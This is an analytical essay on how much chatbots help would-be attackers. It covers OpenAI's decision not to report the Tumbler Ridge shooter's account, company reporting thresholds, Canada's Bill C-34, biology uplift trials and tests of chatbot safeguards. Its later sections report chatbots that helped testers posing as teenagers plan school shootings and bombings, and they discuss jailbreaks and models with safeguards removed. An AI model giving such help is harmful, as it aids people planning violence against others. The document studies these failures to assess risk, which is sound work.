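A plotter who can ask a chatbot may have less reason to ask other people, and so give fewer of them the chance to report him. Data from Strom and colleagues give a rough idea of the possible effect. Public tips and approaches to agents or informants provided the first clue in 24 of the 68 foiled plots. If chatbots had removed all those clues and nothing else had exposed the plots, the authorities would have foiled 44 of the 86 plots (about half) instead of 68 (about four-fifths).

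That is surely much too high, because plotters approach other people for weapons, money and company as well as advice, and a chatbot can replace only the advice. In the example Strom and colleagues give, a plotter asks an informant for help getting explosives. Controls on materials therefore help expose plots even when they don't stop a purchase, because they make plotters depend on other people. A chatbot would probably reduce contact with others most in plots that need the fewest materials, which already involve little contact.

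People may tell a friend about a plan not to get help but because they want approval or are having doubts. A chatbot could take the friend's place, which worries me more than people taking their technical questions to one. Jaswant Singh Chail confided in his AI companion, and we can't know whether he would otherwise have told a person who might have stopped him, or told no one.

Conversations with a chatbot also leave records, which the company may review and a court may later use. This could offset the secrecy a plotter gains by talking to fewer people. In an invented example, a plotter has a 0.5 chance of not being exposed by the people he talks to and a 0.4 chance of not being exposed in any other way, so *u*, his chance of avoiding exposure altogether, is 0.2. A chatbot lets him talk to fewer people, which raises the first chance to 0.6 and *u* to 0.24. If the company's review of his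 conversations leads to his discovery one time in six, *u* falls back to 0.2. If it does so more often, the chatbot has made him easier to catch. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

### What OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at a secondary school, before committing suicide. Another 27 people were injured, according to Jeong (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean news site iNews24.

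OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had come across the attacker eight months earlier, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the attacker's account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, the company found a second account and gave it to the police.

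The word "imminent" seems to me the main weakness in that threshold. It suits someone who says he will attack tonight, but Kaplan estimates that jihadist plots in the United States lasted about nine months on average, so many plotters would not meet the test for most of their planning. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban. No one has publicly established whether the attacker was already planning it in June 2025, so a warning then might have concerned only violent talk.

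According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to see a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

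According to the letter, work on the criteria began "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. A looser rule would have helped in this case only if someone had applied it to accounts OpenAI had already banned. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon later said the company would review earlier cases, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

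In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Lawsuits were already under way. The family of a badly wounded child alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker information and guidance, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Jeong counts seven suits by victims and relatives in April and another 30 in September.

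British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on 21 September. Their case centres on a duty to warn the police. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied this duty to an AI company.

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that management overruled them. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision. Jeong lists what remains unproven, including how specific the conversations were and whether a report would have prevented the attack. Reading the conversations might settle the first question, but OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

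Jeong also points out that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks. If courts punish OpenAI for not reporting what it saw, other companies might respond by reporting more conversations or by monitoring fewer of them.

### How companies decide what to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context and can dismiss them, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It tells no one but the user about most bans for violence.

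OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests, and no figure for an earlier quarter. The total could therefore reflect looser criteria, better detection, more users or more dangerous users. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

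The other story, from BBC reporting republished by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after the information reached them and a day before they believed he might act. He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged by September. He denies any intention to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

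The farmer's case shows how fast a report can travel. The police found a rope and some unidentified substances at his home, and consider the warning confirmed, but stopping him early leaves the same uncertainty as in any foiled plot. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complains that investigators received only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a court could not tell whether the chatbot had discouraged him, gone along with him or led the conversation.

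OpenAI also alerted the authorities, including the electoral court, to at least two men who told ChatGPT that they wanted to attack Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *OpenAI alerta a PF sobre homem que planejou assassinar Lula* (2026). Lula was running for re-election at the time.

Police can also request records themselves, usually after they have a suspect. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. Investigators made more requests in the first half of 2026, with 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. These figures cover every kind of crime, so they don't measure how often the records concern planned attacks.

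A lower threshold for reporting would catch more plotters, but it would also send the police the names of many more people who are writing fiction, venting or unwell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of the plotters and one in a thousand of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then clear 99 percent of the flagged users who are innocent and keep 72 of the plotters. The police would receive 1,072 names, and about 14 in every 15 would belong to people who were not planning an attack.

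That might be acceptable if a report led to a quiet check, but much less so if it led to 54 days in custody. The police would also need enough people to follow up every name. Attacks have gone ahead after officials neglected a good clue, and a large number of weak clues could make such neglect more likely.

### Rules proposed since the shooting

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would regulate chatbot services alongside social media, and its list of harmful content includes incitement to violence and terrorist material, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would have a duty to act "responsibly" and need protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

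Canada's Bill C-34 would require a company to describe any protocol it has for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and to disclose how often it does so, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. The bill would not set a general rule that companies must report dangerous users. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also distinguishes publishing a policy from having a duty to act. A new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

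British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill in June but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

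Others think the bill goes too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, objects to a clause that would make chatbots interrupt a conversation as soon as a user expresses an intention to seriously harm someone. It argues that a company could comply only by monitoring everyone's conversations. OpenAI already scans conversations automatically, so the clause would make its existing practice a legal requirement. It would be a larger change for services that don't scan conversations.

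The law professor Michael Geist (2026) wants companies to start by publishing the standards they use to decide when to go to the police, along with yearly totals of what they disclose. If the standards prove too strict, the government could then set uniform ones. This order seems sensible, since the debate over Tumbler Ridge has been about a threshold that outsiders could not examine until after the shooting. But publishing the standards in broad terms would not show how well reviewers apply them, and the totals would need to include how many reports turned out to be justified.

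The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its implications for constitutional rights. The statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans, so the company will decide how much outsiders can check.

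## Controlled trials of what chatbots add

An uplift trial gives some people a chatbot and others only the baseline, then compares how well the two groups do the same task. Unlike a documented plot, a trial can show how far people would have got on average without a chatbot, provided that enough people take part and the organisers assign them to groups at random.

### How an uplift trial works

Most trials recruit novices, because the main worry is that a chatbot could give an untrained person an expert's abilities. The novices have been people with backgrounds in English or philosophy in some trials and science undergraduates in others. A few trials have recruited biologists with doctorates instead of novices.

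The comparison group can usually use search engines, scientific papers and videos. Keeping this group from using AI takes some effort, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. If people in the group use AI anyway, the trial will understate the uplift.

Organisers also choose whether to leave the chatbot's safeguards on. A trial without them shows what someone could do after a successful jailbreak. Leaving them on comes closer to an ordinary user's experience, but if participants do poorly, it is unclear whether the chatbot refused to help or helped badly.

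In a laboratory trial, success can be a physical result that an instrument measures. The organisers have to use harmless substitutes for anything dangerous, and assume that skill with the substitutes carries over to the real thing. In a written trial, experts score an answer or a plan that nobody carries out. The experts should not know which group produced the work. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

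### The first trials

In a 2024 study, the American research organisation RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the study had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the difference between the groups had a *p*-value of 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. The chatbots had their safeguards on and sometimes refused to help, so the study didn't measure what a model without them could have added.

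OpenAI ran a larger trial, also published in 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet and half also had GPT-4, in a research version with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the chatbot raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. (The threshold framework groups this work with evaluations that had no control group, which is a mistake.)

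Both studies tested models far weaker than today's, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Developers were slow to publish more trials. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a Future of Life Institute survey of seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the chatbot group used a version of Claude without safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* says that trials of this kind showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category.

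### The Active Site trial

All those trials took place on paper. The largest laboratory trial so far ran from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports it in full. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using chatbots, so that the chatbot group would not fail simply for lack of that skill.

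Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The chatbots were three companies' leading models from mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

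The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure, which the organisers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Task | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
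| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a *p*-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of the internet group, a significant difference. The researchers compared several tasks in two different ways, so one comparison could easily look significant by luck. But the chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, so I would guess the benefit is real.

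In the internet group, 55 percent of the novices managed to grow cells using search engines and videos, without a chatbot. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether they are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. For this skill at least, the barrier was lower than the organisers had expected.

The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a few people who started well could put the chatbot group ahead at many steps in a row. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that chatbots helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

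Chatbots seem to have helped most with getting started. Chatbot users made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, and two in five chatbot users never uploaded a picture. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users lost some confidence that the chatbots were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

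*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations to see what had gone wrong. It found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

How long this result will hold depends partly on why the novices failed. A better chatbot might help a lot if they failed because they followed bad advice, but would help only a little if they were clumsy with their hands. The table allows a rough estimate of the effect. Participants could try to produce the virus without finishing the DNA assembly, because the organisers supplied what they needed. If better advice had let everyone in the chatbot group assemble the DNA and nothing else had changed,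 the share completing all three core tasks could have risen from 5 percent to at most 18 percent, the share who produced the virus. Better advice would probably have helped with producing the virus too, so 18 percent is not a ceiling for newer models.

### What four successes against five can rule out

The organisers had planned for far more successes. They assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group (roughly 14 people) and 40 percent of the chatbot group (roughly 31) would complete the core tasks. A trial of this size would rarely miss a gap that large, so the result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not help novices that much.

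The trial can't settle whether chatbots have a smaller effect, because only nine people succeeded in total. The success rate was 5.2 percent in the chatbot group and 6.6 percent in the internet group, a ratio of 0.79. Taken at face value, this means that chatbots reduced success by about a fifth. But if just two more people in the chatbot group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and chatbots would have appeared to help. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent is the right figure for the internet group, the true rate with chatbots could be from under 2 percent to about 17 percent.

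A trial like this could easily miss a real effect. Suppose the true success rate is 5 percent with the internet and 10 percent with a chatbot. We would expect about four successes in the internet group and eight in the chatbot group, but numbers this small vary a good deal from one trial to the next. In about one trial in seven, the chatbot group would do no better than the internet group, even though the chatbot had doubled the chance of success.

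A trial can also find a difference in the right direction that is too small to be statistically significant. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* puts the trial's power at 36 percent for a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6 percent of people succeeding to about 12 percent) and 73 percent for a tripling (to about 17 percent). Most researchers aim for at least 80 percent. In the stage model, doubling the chance of passing one stage doubles the expected number of attacks, so an effect the trial would probably have missed could still be important.

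The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They added this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. It still seems a better guide than the nine successes alone, and it suggests that mid-2025 chatbots probably gave a modest benefit.

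Most experts had expected the chatbot to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result before it came out. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks.

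The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 percent success without chatbots and 40 percent with them. They mainly overrated novices in general, perhaps because people who do this work every day find it hard to remember how difficult it is for a beginner. They expected chatbots to raise success by about a third, which is close to the later statistical estimate, while the superforecasters expected it to double, from 8 to 16 percent.

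The result changed opinions about the danger only slightly. The median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A small change seems about right, because the trial could rule out a large effect but not a moderate one.

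### A smaller laboratory pilot

The few other laboratory trials have been small or short. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had done this kind of work, three days to carry out a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with a chatbot succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

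If the chatbot made no difference, luck would produce a result at least this favourable to the chatbot about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the figures don't show what people could do alone. The totals after a second attempt are unclear. One more person in each group succeeded, which would bring the internet group's total to two, but the paper gives three.

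The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. They first tried a version of the chatbot that could talk and watch video, but people found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The text version they used instead did not have this problem, though its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on detailed observation rather than statistical significance, because people and tasks vary too much. This goes too far, because the Massachusetts trial excluded the very large effect that many experts expected, and observing ten people, however closely, could not have done that. But they are right that a task is useless for measuring uplift if nearly everyone in the comparison group can do it. A task that almost nobody can do has the same drawback, which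 is why the Massachusetts researchers learned more from the cell-growing task than from the three core tasks together.

### Results on paper

Chatbots made a much bigger difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult written questions about biology, alternating between working with chatbots and without them. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training did longer tasks on a computer, which took up to 13 hours, and each had either chatbots or only the internet.

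The study's headline figure, that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which makes the effect look a little larger than it was. Accuracy was about 5 percent without chatbots and just over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The lower end of the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Experts had answered some of the same questions without AI, and novices with chatbots beat them on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices scored 28 percent with chatbots and 5 percent without, while experts scored 22 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A novice with a chatbot can therefore outscore an expert working quickly without one, though most experts now have chatbots too.

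The chatbots often did even better on their own. On two of the tests, the best model scored well above the novices using chatbots. Many of these novices checked the answers or compared one chatbot's answers with another's, which sometimes led them to discard a correct answer. Those who deferred more to the chatbots tended to score higher.

Chatbots did not help on one long task, where participants with chatbots scored 53 percent and those without scored 58 percent. The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, so much of the usual benefit of chatbots may come from finding the right source. The task had other problems, including refusals by some models and a missing part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

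The models had their safeguards on, but nine in ten people in the chatbot group showed no sign of difficulty getting past them, so refusals cannot have lowered the scores much overall.

### Why chatbots help more on paper than in the laboratory

Both studies mostly used the same generation of models, from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models does not explain the difference between the written and laboratory results.

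The difference between the two results could partly be chance. At a starting accuracy of 5 percent, the lowest plausible effect in the written study would multiply correct answers by about 2.4, while the highest plausible effect in the pooled laboratory analysis is 2.6. These ranges overlap slightly, so the true effect could be the same size in both. But the central estimates are far apart, at about 3.5 and 1.4, and there are good reasons to expect a real difference.

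In a written test, someone can copy a chatbot's correct answer without understanding it, and the score then mostly measures the chatbot's knowledge. In a laboratory, a novice has to turn the answer into something physical and notice when it isn't working. Deferring to the chatbot raised scores in the written study, where the chatbots knew more than the people using them. In the laboratory, the advice was often wrong, and a novice who trusted it could lose days.

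Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Peter Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. If so, lack of training can't fully explain the novices' results.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from chatbots than complete novices could. The Massachusetts trial found no sign of this when it compared participants with more and less experience, but it had excluded anyone with much experience. A trial with final-year biology students, for example, would be a better test.

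### Trials of 2026 models

No laboratory trial of comparable size has yet reported results for the models of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an explanation by one of the Massachusetts trial's senior authors. The trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and they launched four new leading models while the trial was running.

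The article proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. A company could tighten its safeguards if a later trial found more uplift than expected. This would not work for an open-weight model, which its maker cannot recall.

Some newer evidence from written trials appears in system cards, the documents developers publish with new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

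The 12 people who used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The best plan had two critical errors. The company had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result.

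A fall from 6.6 errors to 4.3 is hard to translate into a chance of success. Every plan would have failed if followed exactly, whichever model the biologists had used. But someone working in a laboratory would try to find and fix mistakes, and would have fewer to find. A written trial can't show how many they would notice.

The groups were also too small for fine comparisons. People using the still older Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors on average, fewer than those using its successor, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview made 4.0 errors when it wrote the plans alone, so the biologists with doctorates seem to have added little or nothing.

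In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe. The graders judged none of the plans to be both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable starting idea without objecting. The card describes no comparison group for this trial, so the graders had to judge how much of each plan was due to the model.

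*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's tests now focus on whether a model could replace or speed up experts. Treating the models this way is a sensible precaution, but it gives the company less reason to measure what novices can do. The reviewers want Anthropic to run larger trials with people.

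Reflection's November 2026 report on its Beam model includes a trial that was too small to settle much. Twenty people with no scientific training had five hours to write a plan, ten using Beam and ten using another company's model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with the other model, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the others scored zero. One person in the second group scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.

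Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion would normally be impossible without an internet-only group, which the trial lacked, but here the scores offer some support for it. A typical participant scored zero and could not have done worse with the internet alone. However, the worry about novices is that a few of them might succeed, and a trial with ten people per group provides almost no evidence about such rare successes. If one novice in 20 could write a dangerous plan with a chatbot's help, a group of ten would have a 60 percent chance of including no such person. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

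### How the designs compare

The largest written trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* in July 2026, avoids several of these weaknesses. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with an unreleased Amazon model, some with a search engine, and some with a search engine on the first day and the model on the second. This let the researchers measure the model's help with creating a plan separately from its help with improving one.

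Between four and six experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed to it. Amazon's researchers had defined "material" uplift in advance as an improvement that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the length of the scale, both for new plans and for improved ones. The model met this standard for one of the four kinds of weapon, which was not biological. Amazon then added safeguards for that kind, and says there was no material uplift when the test was repeated.

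Setting the standard in advance improves on earlier trials, because nobody can move the threshold after seeing the results. The standard is demanding, though, and a model that fails to meet it may still have helped. It requires an increase of a tenth of the scale, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. If a model raised the estimated chance of success from 1 percent to 8 percent, the increase would not count as material, even though it was eightfold. For one kind of weapon, at least one panel of experts put the average chance that a model-assisted plan would cause mass casualties below 3 percent, so a ten-point increase on that measure was impossible. The model could still have met the standard on another measure, such as the accuracy of a single stage.

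| Trial | Participants | Compared with | What the graders assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 novices | Internet | Laboratory results | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet | Laboratory results | 3 of 5 succeeded first time, against 1 of 5 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Internet | Written answers and computer tasks | About 17% correct, against 5% |
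| Anthropic (first trial) | 28 biologists with doctorates | Internet and an older model | Written plans | 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with the older model |
| Reflection | 20 novices | Another company's model | Written plans | Average score 0.4, against 6.6; typical score zero in both groups |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* | 527 people with limited training | Internet | Written plans | Material uplift for one of four kinds of weapon |

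The trials with the clearest results are the least like an actual attack. Written answers are cheap to collect, and each person can produce many, so researchers can detect small effects. In the laboratory, each person produces only a few results over several weeks, and most are failures. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group. Giving people more time, so that more of them succeed, might be cheaper than recruiting that many.

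None of these trials tested knives, vehicles, guns or bombs, the weapons that terrorists mostly use. We can't assume the results apply to those weapons, because simple attacks leave little for a chatbot to add and bomb-making takes different practical skills from laboratory biology. The laboratory results still suggest caution about any test in which a chatbot only has to describe how something works.

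The trials also leave out most of what stops a plot. In Massachusetts the organisers provided the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to hide from the police. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 13 left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 12 of the 76 without, and both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. These results don't support the idea that a chatbot makes a long and difficult task feel easier, or Klempner's expectation that fewer plotters will give up if they have chatbots. But the participants were volunteers doing legal work for an hourly wage, so they are a poor guide to how plotters behave.

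## What tests of chatbot safeguards show about real help

Several of the trials gave people chatbots without safeguards, so they did not show whether a plotter could get such a chatbot. In a safeguard test, testers send harmful requests to a chatbot and record whether it refuses, usually without involving anyone who would have to use the answers. The results are a better measure of how often safeguards fail than of how much chatbots help attackers, though news reports often treat them as a measure of the latter.

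### When a jailbreak makes a difference

A jailbreak gives a plotter real help only if four conditions hold:

1. The chatbot would otherwise have refused.
2. The answer goes beyond what the plotter could easily find elsewhere.
3. The answer is correct.
4. The plotter can act on it.

Someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards gains nothing if it only gives them a passage they could have read in a library book. A correct laboratory procedure also helps very little if they have no laboratory and no practical skill.

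Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter gets 100 answers from a jailbroken chatbot. The chatbot would have given 30 of them without the jailbreak. A search would have turned up everything in half of the other 70, which leaves 35. If four in five of those are correct, 28 remain, and if the plotter can act on a quarter of them, the jailbreak has produced seven useful answers.

The true number of useful answers could well be lower than separate averages suggest. Answers to simple questions tend to be correct and easy to use, but a plotter could easily find them elsewhere. Hard questions are more likely to produce answers that go beyond a search, though these are also more likely to contain mistakes and require skills the plotter lacks. But seven useful answers may be enough if one of them solves the problem holding up the plot.

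Uplift trials measure the combined effect of the last three conditions, because people with a chatbot can do better than people with the internet only if the chatbot's answers are new to them, correct and usable. Safeguard tests mainly measure the first condition, and they differ a good deal in how much else they check.

### Ten chatbots and a teenage user

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers used 18 scenarios in which they posed as 13-year-old boys planning a school shooting, an assassination or a bombing. About three-quarters of the 720 responses gave help that an attacker could act on.

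ASIS, an association of security professionals, explains that the researchers also put clues to the user's hatreds into their prompts so that a chatbot could work out what he intended. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Only one consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76 percent of its responses, and it often suggested a crisis helpline.

These chatbots gave help in three quarters of their answers when the user simply asked, so a jailbreak could have made a difference to at most the remaining quarter. The study is evidence that the safeguards were weak, and a reason to think that jailbreaks mattered less for requests of this kind than people tend to assume.

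The scores record whether a chatbot assisted, but they don't measure whether a search engine would have served just as well or whether anyone could have carried out the advice. Because the prompts contained so many clues, the study mainly tested whether chatbots recognize a user's intent. That matters if plotters now confide in chatbots as they once did in friends, since a chatbot that fails to recognize their intent misses a warning that an attentive friend might have caught. The persona was also plausible, given how many of the people arrested over recent plots in Europe were minors.

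Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour but still striking. Each chatbot gave 72 of the 720 responses, four per scenario, and its answers within a scenario were probably similar. If all 72 were independent, a score of 75 percent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. If the four answers in each scenario were practically the same, the margin would be about 20 points. The results are precise enough to conclude that most of the chatbots did badly, but not to rank those with similar scores.

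CCDH's summary, reposted by beSpacific as *Killer Apps*, connects the results to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The connection is looser than it looks, because OpenAI's system did flag the shooter, and the failure was in deciding whom to tell.

### Measuring answers against a web search

A benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet, goes further towards measuring uplift. The group's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that testers put almost 2,500 questions to 27 AI models. They asked no follow-up questions and did not try again after a refusal.

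The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. The remaining 28 percent fell into smaller categories. A test that looked only at the opening sentence would have counted 72 percent of responses as refusals.

The organisation judged that around a third of all responses gave usable uplift. To decide this, it used software to run equivalent web searches, collecting what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how much more the chatbots' responses offered. For the most dangerous kinds of weapon, it also considered whether the answers were accurate. For these weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results, and nine gave answers that the organisation judged both accurate and usable.

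This improves on counting refusals because it includes a baseline. But the third of responses counted as uplift make up about three-quarters of those that were not full refusals, which is surprisingly high for a subject on which so much is already public. The figure depends heavily on how good the searches were and how strictly the graders compared the results. Some of what the benchmark counts as uplift is probably saved effort, because a complete answer that fits the question can look like more than scattered web pages even when a patient person could have assembled the same answer from them.

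The choice of models also affects the average. Of the 27, 23 were open-weight, including two versions with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, and every answer from those two counted as uplift, leaving them out would lower the overall share from about 33 percent to about 28 percent. The conclusion would still hold, but the average describes this collection of models rather than the chatbots that most people use.

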